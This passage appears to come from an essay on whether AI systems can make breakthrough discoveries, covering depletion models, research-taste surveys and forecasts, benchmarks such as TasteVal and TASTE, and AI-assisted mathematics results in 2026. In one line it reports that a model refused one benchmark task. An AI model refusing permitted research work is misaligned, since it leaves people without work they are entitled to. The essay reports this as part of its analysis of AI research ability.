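Suppose that agents can reach only half the apples, while people can reach them all. For each million dollars spent, people pick just under 10% of the apples that are left (*r* = 0.1), and agents work ten times as fast for the same money (*s* = 1). If a company spends $2.2 million on agents, they pick eight ninths of the low apples, which is 44% of the whole crop. Hiring people to pick as many would cost $5.9 million. But with another $2.2 million, agents would pick only 5% of the original crop, while people would pick 11%.

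The company should therefore switch from agents to people when the next dollar does equally well on either. Cunningham and Shetty show that this happens when spending on agents reaches

*A* = (1/*s*) · ln[*λ*(*s* − *r*) / ((1 − *λ*)*r*)].

In the example, this is ln 9 million dollars, or about $2.2 million. However much is spent on agents, they can't pick more than half the crop, which people could pick for $6.9 million.

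Then a better model arrives that can reach 70% of the original apples. After another $2.0 million of spending on agents, the share of apples left falls from 56% to 33%, and the agents stall again. Cunningham and Shetty contrast these one-time jumps with other forecasting models, in which better AI permanently speeds up research. They expect overall progress to look smoother, because companies release new models often and each human discovery gives agents new improvements to find.

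Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents can contribute about a week of professional labour. This estimate is rough, and elsewhere in the same note they put it at about a month.

Everyone in this model has the same ability and can reach every apple, so an agent stalling is not evidence that the high apples need rare ability.

In the model, people also pick high and low apples at the same rate, so decades of human work leave the proportion of low apples unchanged. If people picked the low ones first, as in the example with 1,000 ideas, agents would find fewer within reach and stall sooner.

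An idea can also be hard to reach because it is expensive to test. Cunningham and Shetty guess that this is true of most remaining improvements to pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training a language model. One reason is that finding out whether a change works at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money. New ways of prompting a model are cheap to test, so agents can find improvements there by trying many variations.

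### If the higher apples are bigger

The apple-picking equation gives every apple the same value. To allow for apples of different value, we can let *λ* be the share of the remaining value that agents can reach, instead of the share of apples. The table below keeps the other numbers from the example, with half the apples still within reach.

| Value of a high apple, compared with a low one | Share of value within reach | Worth spending on agents | Human spending this replaces | Most that agents could ever replace |
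|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 80% | $3.6 million | $15.0 million | $16.1 million |
| The same | 50% | $2.2 million | $5.9 million | $6.9 million |
| 4 times | 20% | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | $2.2 million |
| 9 times | 10% | Nothing | Nothing | $1.1 million |

When high apples are worth nine times as much, the agents' speed only just makes up for the low value of what they pick, so they are no better than people even at the start. In the example with 1,000 ideas, hard and easy ideas were equally valuable at first, but the hard ideas left were on average 3.7 times as valuable as the easy ones left. Depletion could therefore move a field from the second row of the table almost to the third. Iyer and a co-author need something like this to infer from the model that AI can't find groundbreaking ideas.

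Some evidence suggests that deeper ideas do not always bring bigger gains. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Over 77 records, they cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Cunningham and Shetty count among the deep contributions a new training algorithm called Muon, which cut the time by 21%, and a design borrowed from image processing, which cut it by 8%. But combining several well-known techniques cut it by 32%, and importing an existing tool for the attention calculation cut it by 30%. The patches credited to AI systems cut it by only about 1% each.

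So some of the largest gains in this competition needed no deep insight from the contestants, although somebody had to invent the techniques they imported. The percentages also exclude an idea's value elsewhere. Developers of much larger models have since adopted Muon, so its total value is far greater than its effect on the competition.

Even if the high apples are much bigger, agents that pick the low ones could still help people reach the high ones sooner. Cunningham and Shetty leave out AI's help to human researchers and assume that people can't direct their search. If people had been spending half their effort on low apples and agents took over that work, people could put all their effort into the high apples and pick them twice as fast.

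### Choosing among scarce experiments

Freeing researchers' time helps less if they have no compute to test more ideas. In Epoch AI's example of a company that can run only ten large experiments, a superstar gets three insights from them and a very good researcher gets two, so the latter would need 15 experiments to get three. If each experiment costs $50 million, the superstar's better choices save the company $250 million.

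Epoch AI also mentions "yolo runs", in which a researcher makes many ambitious changes to a model at once, relying on intuition that they will work together. Most people would have to test the changes one by one. A researcher who can combine ten changes successfully needs one training run instead of ten.

An AI system might write and analyse experiments perfectly but choose them badly, so that only one in ten produces an insight. It would need 30 experiments to match the superstar. A thousand copies would do no better than one if they all chose equally badly, because the company could still run only ten experiments. This is the strongest argument for step 4. Automating the rest of research may help little if compute limits the number of experiments and only people with good research taste can choose them well.

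But routine work also affects how much a company learns from its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider an AI system that codes as well as the best human programmers and 30 times as fast, but may be no better at choosing experiments than earlier systems. They guess at its effects as follows:

- Coding would no longer leave computers waiting, so the company could put all its compute behind its most important project for a while (1.5 to 3 times as much progress).
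- Researchers could redesign experiments to use less compute (1.2 to 2 times).
- The system could find bugs beforehand and stop failed experiments early (1.2 to 2 times).
- Experiments could be more elaborate, for example by testing several variables at once (1.1 to 1.5 times).

These guesses multiply to 5.8 after a small deduction because copies of one system share the same blind spots. Kokotajlo and Lifland round this down to a fivefold speed-up and stress that the true figure could be much higher or lower. Even a twofold speed-up from better coding alone would contradict step 4.

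### Turning taste into a multiplier

To forecast what happens once AI also chooses the experiments, Kokotajlo and Lifland needed to know how much taste varies among people. They asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times, with better choice of experiments accounting for a factor of 3.25.

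A real company employs people of varying ability, so replacing everyone with the best should gain less than replacing a staff of median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it would gain half as much on a logarithmic scale, which makes the factor √6.25, or 2.5. They then combined it with other guesses about an AI system that matches the best human researcher:

- Thinking 30 times as fast would multiply progress by only 7, because each experiment would still take as long as before.
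- Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply it by 3.
- Raising everyone to the level of the best would multiply it by 2.5.
- The loss of diversity would multiply it by somewhere between about 0.25 and 0.95.

The result was about 25 times the progress that humans would make alone. They then supposed that a still better system would exceed the best human by twice as much as the best human exceeds the median, again on a logarithmic scale. That multiplies the result by a further 3.25², or about 10, bringing it to about 250 times.

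The last step is very sensitive to the survey result. If the true gap in choosing experiments is a factor of 2 instead of 3.25, the further factor is 4 and the total is 100. If the gap is 5, the total is 625. Kokotajlo and Lifland also believe that a system at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best humans, partly because differences between people show no sign of levelling off at the top, though they call part of this reasoning "highly speculative".

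In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published a replacement called the AI Futures Model. It defines research effort as research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. In the model, taste follows a log-normal distribution among human researchers, and someone at the 99.9th percentile learns 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Each standard deviation of taste therefore multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5. The corresponding figure for citations per paper in the *Q*-model of physicists' careers was 1.6, which is close given how different the methods are.

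The model then extends this curve to AI. As AI systems improve, their taste rises by standard deviations on the human scale. Without the model's upper limit on taste, a system nine standard deviations above the median would learn about 45 times as much from each experiment. Nobody has observed a researcher near that level, so we can't check whether the curve continues that far.

Better taste speeds up research, but depletion slows it down. In 38% of simulations with Lifland's preferred settings, improvements in taste alone are fast enough to make progress accelerate. In the typical case, if taste were the only thing improving, depletion would make each doubling of research speed take 20% longer than the one before.

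Forethought's later model instead converts an improvement in researchers' quality into the number of additional researchers who would speed up progress as much. It then treats better AI systems as if they were more numerous. Under its central assumptions, training systems with ten times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) would make them capable enough to do research four times as fast. A calculation based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gave 2.2 times. After three tenfold increases, research would be 64 times as fast by the first estimate and about 11 times as fast by the second.

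All these numbers rest on very little evidence. The survey's eight respondents were friends of the forecasters, and they were guessing about hypothetical companies. A later survey, which the AI Futures team used to check the shape of the taste curve, had 12 respondents. People who work beside famous researchers may have a good sense of how much those researchers contribute, but they may also credit them with results that partly came from having a large team and compute budget.

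The answers also depend on how one asks the question. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an earlier survey in which five researchers imagined 30 fast AI copies of every employee. When asked directly, the researchers expected overall progress to speed up about fivefold, but their estimates for the separate causes multiplied to about 14. One of Kokotajlo and Lifland's own methods had a similar problem. It gave a multiplier of 417 for the system that matches the best human researcher, and they set that figure aside because it felt too high.

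### A gap of several times

If the survey is roughly right, it supports only a weak version of step 2. The 3.25-fold gap between the median and the best researcher is large, but half of the company's researchers could close it by running at most 3.25 times as many experiments. An AI system would therefore not need the taste of a genius to make most of the same discoveries, although it would use more compute.

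This comparison leaves out how selective the companies are. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the median researcher at a leading company has at least three times, and possibly ten times, the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide. The best people at these companies would then have about 10 to 30 times the taste of the worldwide median. An AI system at that median would be at a serious disadvantage wherever experiments are expensive.

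An average gap can also hide a threshold. Suppose a company's median researchers could have made 99 of its last 100 discoveries, but only its best researcher could have made the other one. Answers to a question about the overall speed of research would barely reflect this, even if that one discovery were worth more than the other 99 combined. The survey results show no sign of such a threshold, but they can't rule one out.

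### A reach that rises with each generation

For the rare-ability argument to hold, AI must also stop improving before it reaches the valuable ideas. In the apple-picking model, the agents' reach is fixed only until the next generation arrives. Cunningham and Shetty add a version in which the apples are improvements to AI itself, so each harvest makes the next robot taller. If robots work alone, progress sustains itself when

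*f*(*λ*) · *β* > 1,

where *f*(*λ*) measures how densely apples hang at the robot's present height, and *β* is how much height the robot gains from a given harvest.

Suppose a new generation can reach one centimetre higher. If the product is 1.2, the apples in that centimetre let the next generation reach another 1.2 centimetres, the one after that another 1.44, and so on. If the product is 0.8, the next gains are only 0.8 and 0.64 centimetres, and even endless generations would add only five centimetres in total. A robot can therefore get stuck below a stretch of the tree with few apples, even if many large ones grow higher up.

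Depletion makes such a stretch more likely, because people may already have picked the apples just above the robot's reach. But people keep picking at every height, and larger computers can also raise the reach of the next generation of robots. Cunningham and Shetty describe this version as a proof of concept and don't estimate how dense the apples are in practice. The robot's height also isn't capped at the human level, so a robot that kept growing would eventually reach apples that no person could pick.

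## Tests of whether AI can choose good experiments

Step 3 of the rare-ability argument is that AI lacks the ability behind great discoveries and will not gain it soon. Researchers have begun to test parts of this claim directly by asking AI systems to make decisions that require research taste, such as which of two ideas will work or which experiment to run next. *TastyBench*, a post from December 2025, distinguishes strategic taste, used to choose which problem to work on, from tactical taste, used to choose how to approach it. In the tests so far, the best AI systems match or beat experts at tactical choices but fall short of them at strategic ones. However, the tests of strategic taste mostly measure agreement with other people, which is a doubtful way to detect rare insight.

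### Guessing which idea will work

In June 2025, AI systems without special training were still poor at predicting the outcome of research. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. They asked models to predict which idea in each pair had done better on a set of standard tests. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 were right about half the time, even when they could search earlier papers. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, their system was right on about 77% of 1,585 new pairs. On unpublished projects, it was right 63.6% of the time.

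Twenty-five researchers also judged 45 of the harder pairs, all about language processing, with five researchers on each pair. The majority of the five was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). That difference may be due to chance, and the researchers spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Still, the task is clearly hard for people who work in the field. Counting only the best researcher on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised the human score only to 60%.

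Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. GPT-5 was right 61.1% of the time without special training. A much smaller model (eight billion parameters) reached 77.1% after training on past results. The main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so the small model may partly have learned which families of methods did well in those years. But if a small model can learn this skill from about 10,000 examples, the skill is unlikely to be one that only a few people can have.

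In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute such predictions can save for a research agent, an AI system that proposes and runs its own experiments. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose which one to run. On 20 machine-learning tasks, the agent needed about 15 hours to reach the score that otherwise took 24 hours.

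Foster and colleagues also calculated that the agent's average score would have risen from 0.684 to 0.748 if it could have tried all 15 candidates each time, without using extra resources, and kept the best. A model that ran small pilot experiments before choosing raised the score to 0.729, which is 70% of the gain from perfect choices. The study compared the model with random choice, not with people, so it shows that the model's taste was useful but not whether a person's would have been better.

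### Experiments on a given problem

A researcher also has to learn from each result what to try next. The most thorough test of this is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which separates designing experiments from programming them. The person or model being tested acts as the Researcher, who describes experiments in words and reads reports on the results but writes no code. An AI system called the Coder, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiments on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. The Coder is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a machine. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours overall.

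Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The tasks cover areas such as choosing training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. In an example task that they published because they had not used it, the Researcher has about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them. A small model then trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts good text in all nine languages.

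The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read up on the relevant field for four to 16 hours beforehand, and none were allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

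compute multiplier = compute the expert needed ÷ compute the model needed to reach the same score.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the final score of the weaker attempt. If a model needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40, its multiplier is 2. If the expert needs 10 hours to reach the score the model had after 40, the model's multiplier is 0.25. The table below gives results for some of the 20 models.

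| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | – | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

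Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much compute as the best expert. The model's figure is an average over six attempts at each task, while the human figure is the best of about three, so a comparison with a typical expert would favour the model even more. The model's average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person's.

The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the tasks. The 2.3 figure is also partly indirect. A comparison with the experts can't measure how far a model exceeds their best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared the newest models with the older Opus 5.0 and converted the results.

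The experts may also have been at a disadvantage because they couldn't see or write the code. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its multiplier was almost the same as when it worked through the Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn report no such check for the experts, who may be more used to getting ideas from working with their own code.

### A faster trend and a slower one

Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). Final scores have doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period and show no significant acceleration.

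The trends in the multiplier and the final score are compatible. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the multiplier doubled a little over three times and the final score rose by 0.48. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the multiplier doubled three times and the score rose by 0.44. In both periods, each doubling of the multiplier went with a rise of about 0.14 in the final score. Scores improve slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a small lead in the final score can correspond to a large saving in compute.

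The 2.3 figure matters more to a company with too few graphics processors. The final score is more relevant to whether AI finds things that experts would have missed, and Opus 5.5 leads by only 14% there.

Models also lack some good habits. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the results of identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models do seem to be getting better at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts. The newest models' error was halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the minimum that random variation makes unavoidable.

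Real research rarely comes with a reliable score, so Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models for four of the tasks. The models had to build their own tests of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop is not statistically significant. The experts had seen the scores and might also have done worse without them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test based on 129 moments when one of the company's researchers, working with Claude, took a wrong turn. Models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately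 chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these results show that models are improving but not that they have better judgement than the researchers.

### What the trend would mean for forecasts

Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast taste improves into the AI Futures Model from the previous section. They measured progress by the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general score for AI models. On TasteVal, the compute multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on this index. Kokotajlo had assumed about eight points per doubling in his settings for the AI Futures Model.

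With the faster rate, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes AI progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. The extrapolations assume that the recent trend continues, that it also applies to the much larger experiments at leading companies, and that AI gets better at choosing problems, which TasteVal doesn't test, as quickly as it gets better at designing experiments.

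They also used the estimate in an economic model by Cunningham and colleagues. If AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers, algorithmic progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If people still receive a third of research spending, progress becomes self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. So if human researchers are still needed, that could keep progress from becoming self-sustaining, whether or not those researchers have a rare ability.

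The way models achieved their scores is another reason for caution. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- Tuned submissions adjust the settings of an existing recipe.
- Composed submissions combine published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions change the structure of at least one component.
- Invented submissions contain at least one component that is new to the literature.

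The better attempts were more often composed or modified, but none of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress has come from "shallow and moderate optimization" and may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### Judging and proposing projects

AI systems do worse at judging whether a project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

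Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. On these 92 pairs, other researchers' scores supported that researcher's preference 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and most other models were close to 50%. Each model's figure is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

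One mistake explains part of the gap. Each proposal answered a question, and the models focused on how well it did so, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. This implies that it agreed on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 percentage points better on those 18 pairs. This mistake seems easier to fix than a lack of insight.

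In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) studied how AI systems choose among their own ideas. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, predicted how each would turn out and ranked them from most to least worthwhile. Each model did this once as a single agent and once as a team. Other AI systems then attempted all 415 experiments, whatever their rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

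The agent ranked the auditors' favourite of the five experiments first 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first would have worked almost as well, since the ranking improved on it by only three percentage points (95% interval −8 to 15). The agent predicted outcomes better than a simple base rate, but a fresh copy of the same model, which had seen only the paper and the five proposals, did about as well as the agent that had designed the experiments.

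The agents did show some judgement, because the experiment they wrote first was a much better choice than a random one. They may do most of their choosing when they decide what to write down first. They also knew that all five experiments would run whatever their rank, so they had little reason to think hard about the order. Kanke did not have human researchers rank the same experiments, and people might also do little better than going with their first idea.

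The largest of these studies, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, November 2026), asked AI systems to come up with projects from the literature of a whole field. Six models had access to papers from four areas of AI research, published up to the end of 2025. Zhong and colleagues compared the models' more than 90,000 proposals with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The AI proposals matched the 2026 papers 26% as closely in their citations and 18% as closely in their ideas.

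Writing more proposals didn't help much. Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write between 3.8 and 17 times as many proposals as the original 300, enough to equal the number of human papers in each area. The match rose slightly and then levelled off far below the human level, as we would expect if one model's attempts are not independent. The proposals often addressed the same problem as a human paper but rarely took the same approach. For example, one human paper reduced the overhead of loading parts of a mixture-of-experts model by retraining the component that chooses which parts to use. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and tried to predict which parts it would need.

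Matching later papers is a poor measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched more human ideas than any other model. But when 11 reviewers scored proposals and human papers without knowing which was which, Llama 4 Scout's proposals received by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few human ideas, but its proposals were rated 46.9, close to the human papers' 49.5.

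The reviews are better evidence of a gap. AI proposals scored an average of 50 for expected success, while human papers scored 71. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47, so most of them were probably not brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. But people usually publish a paper only after the idea has worked, while nobody had tried the AI proposals. Most of the six models were also small or cheap, and none of the six appears in the table above.

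### Results against opinions

Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 1.29 on TasteVal, slightly above the best experts, but agreed with researchers on TASTE only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Since the same model took both tests, the difference in results comes from the tasks and how they are scored, not from the choice of models.

| Test | Who chose the problem | What decided the score | AI compared with people |
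|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Human researchers | Measured results | Ahead on 45 pairs |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Human researchers | Measured results | Ahead |
| Baig and colleagues | Mostly human researchers | Other researchers' preferences | Behind |
| Kanke | The AI system | AI auditors who saw the results | No comparison |
| Zhong and colleagues | The AI system | Match with later papers, and reviewers' scores | Behind |

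AI does better than people in tests scored by measured results, and worse in tests that depend on people's opinions or choices. This may be because AI is worse at the strategic part of research, or because opinions are a poor guide to which research will succeed. In the test by Wen and colleagues, five researchers couldn't tell, even by majority vote, which idea had worked better. Kanke cites work by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones, but the AI ideas lost their advantage once researchers had carried out the ideas. So opinions formed beforehand can also be too favourable to AI.

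Existing tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has let AI systems and people choose their own problems and then compared what the research achieved. Such a test would be slow and expensive, since the value of a problem may not be clear for years.

The tests also differ in how much feedback they give. The leading models ran about 23 experiments per attempt in TasteVal, so they could recover from a bad guess, whereas in TASTE a model had to judge each pair without running any experiments. A system that learns well from results can do well on TasteVal even if its first guesses are poor. That ability is useful in a field where experiments are cheap, but it helps less when a company can afford only one large training run.

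### Ordinary competence and rare insight

The human baselines in these tests come from competent researchers, not from the few people to whom the rare-ability argument attributes breakthroughs. The experts in TasteVal were strong, but none of their submissions was invented either: 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. TasteVal does show that the best models now have the ordinary skill of designing experiments on a well-defined problem, but it can't show whether a machine can invent, because experts can do well on it without inventing anything.

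A valuable idea doesn't always have to be invented in this sense, either. Most parts of the Transformer had already appeared in other papers, so it might have counted as composed or modified. If AI can combine known components well, it may be able to make similar discoveries. But TasteVal doesn't show that a model would have identified the combination worth scaling up.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey allows a rough comparison with exceptional researchers. In it, the best researcher at a leading company was 3.25 times as good at choosing experiments as the median one. If TasteVal's experts were like that median researcher, and if its results carried over to large training runs, Opus 5.5 would be about 70% of the way from the median to the best on a logarithmic scale. At the recent rate of improvement, models would cover the rest in about six weeks. Both assumptions are doubtful. TasteVal's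 experiments used a single processor and gave quick, reliable feedback, while much of a top researcher's advantage may be in knowing what to do without such feedback.

Agreement with other researchers is a worse test of rare insight than of ordinary professional judgement. Someone who backed neural networks in 2000 would have disagreed with most of the field and scored badly on a test like TASTE. The filters that Baig and colleagues used add to this problem, because they favour pairs on which researchers agree, and researchers are likely to disagree about an unusual idea. IdeaTaste has the same problem, since a proposal ten years ahead of its time would match none of the next year's papers. A low score on either test suggests that AI lacks ordinary professional judgement, but even a high score would not have shown rare insight.

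rTaste comes closest to measuring uncommon ideas. Three AI reviewers judged whether each experiment went beyond the original paper and whether more than a few out of ten researchers would have thought of it. Of the 415 experiments, 73 passed this test and were also sound, valuable and new. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, proposed two thirds of the experiments that the reviewers considered uncommon in this way. These were small experiments that ran for at most 45 minutes, and only AI systems judged them, so they are a long way from breakthroughs.

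The models were better at producing these uncommon experiments than at recognising them. When Kanke asked separate copies of the models to rank the proposals, they put an uncommon experiment first less often than a random pick would have. The agents that had proposed the experiments did so about as often as a random pick. With a single agent, proposing five experiments and running them all cost about $15 on average, so a laboratory could run every one and see which worked. If each experiment cost $50 million, it could not run them all and would probably leave out the uncommon ones.

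## What AI systems have discovered so far, and how

AI systems have also made discoveries, most of them in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In 2026, they solved several of the most famous open problems. If the most valuable ideas needed an ability that AI lacks, we would expect AI to have solved many minor problems but not the famous ones.

### Four thousand problems

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reported that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

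Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at the release more closely in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for research at this level.

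Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. A mathematician earns that much in between a week and two months.

OpenAI's model made progress on a larger share of important problems than of other problems. The 372 include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, so the model made progress on at least 18% of the listed problems it tried, compared with at most 8% of the others. AI systems drew up that list, and OpenAI may have put more effort into famous problems. But if people had already found the easier valuable ideas, and AI had trouble with the same ideas as people, the model should have had a lower success rate on the important problems.

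One of the 372 results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Standard methods give approximate answers to many optimisation problems. The conjecture implies that getting even slightly better answers is at least as hard as the satisfiability problem that Cook studied.

Another famous result that month was about the 3SUM problem, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The known methods took time roughly proportional to *n*², and computer scientists had assumed that no method could have an exponent below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted that assumption with a method whose exponent is 1.9992. It also reduced the exponent for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska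 Williams then simplified and strengthened it.

The saving has no practical use, because *n*^0.0008 is only about 1.02 for a list of a billion numbers. The result matters because researchers had relied on both assumptions to argue that many other problems have no faster solution.

Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991 and limits how tightly waves can concentrate. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), two other central conjectures follow from it. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a shape can take up if it contains a needle pointing in each direction. People had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only the year before, and the new result covers every dimension.

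### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln *x*, independently of the others. According to the hypothesis, the actual number of primes up to *n* differs from what this random model predicts by not much more than √*n*.

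Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis that summer. Claude failed to solve it, but improved a known bound on how many zeros of Riemann's zeta function lie where the hypothesis places them. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

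OpenAI's October release then included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which limits the error to about *n*^(7/8). At *n* = 10^16, that limit is about 10^14, compared with 10^8 for √*n*. Even so, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written in 17.4 million lines of Lean, which he had found with Claude. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in it, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

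Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting 2035.

With 4,000 problems to try, some famous ones were likely to be easy for AI. But the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that this can't explain the case of the Riemann hypothesis, because for decades people had named it in advance as the test of dangerously advanced AI.

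How much Alpöge contributed is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the letter in which Alpöge describes the work. The proof descends from a method that Stepanov used for a simpler number system, where the equivalent of the hypothesis comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. One builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and makes each zero count *M* times. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so

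number of solutions ≤ *d*/*M*.

The larger *M* is, the tighter the limit. But repeated zeros involve derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative.

Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating the repeated zeros with a chain of √*X* operations called theta lifts, where *X* is the length of the sum over the primes. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The work built on an OpenAI result that AI had found. Alpöge's timeline starts with that result on 6 October and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

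A specialist therefore chose the approach to the most famous problem, so a weaker version of step 3 could still be true, that AI needs a gifted partner for the greatest discoveries. But a gifted person who can finish such a proof in six weeks is far more productive than before, which contradicts step 4.

The hypothesis may also turn out to be a near-multiple. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it has problems and is far from ready. If his approach works, AI may have brought the result forward by only a few years. If it fails and Tao's guess was right, AI brought the result forward by 24 years.

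### How new the ideas were

In March, Tao had said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof of the weaker statement fits the second description. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof needed no new concepts, though mathematicians had expected that it would. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of its techniques came from Dunn and Radziwiłł.

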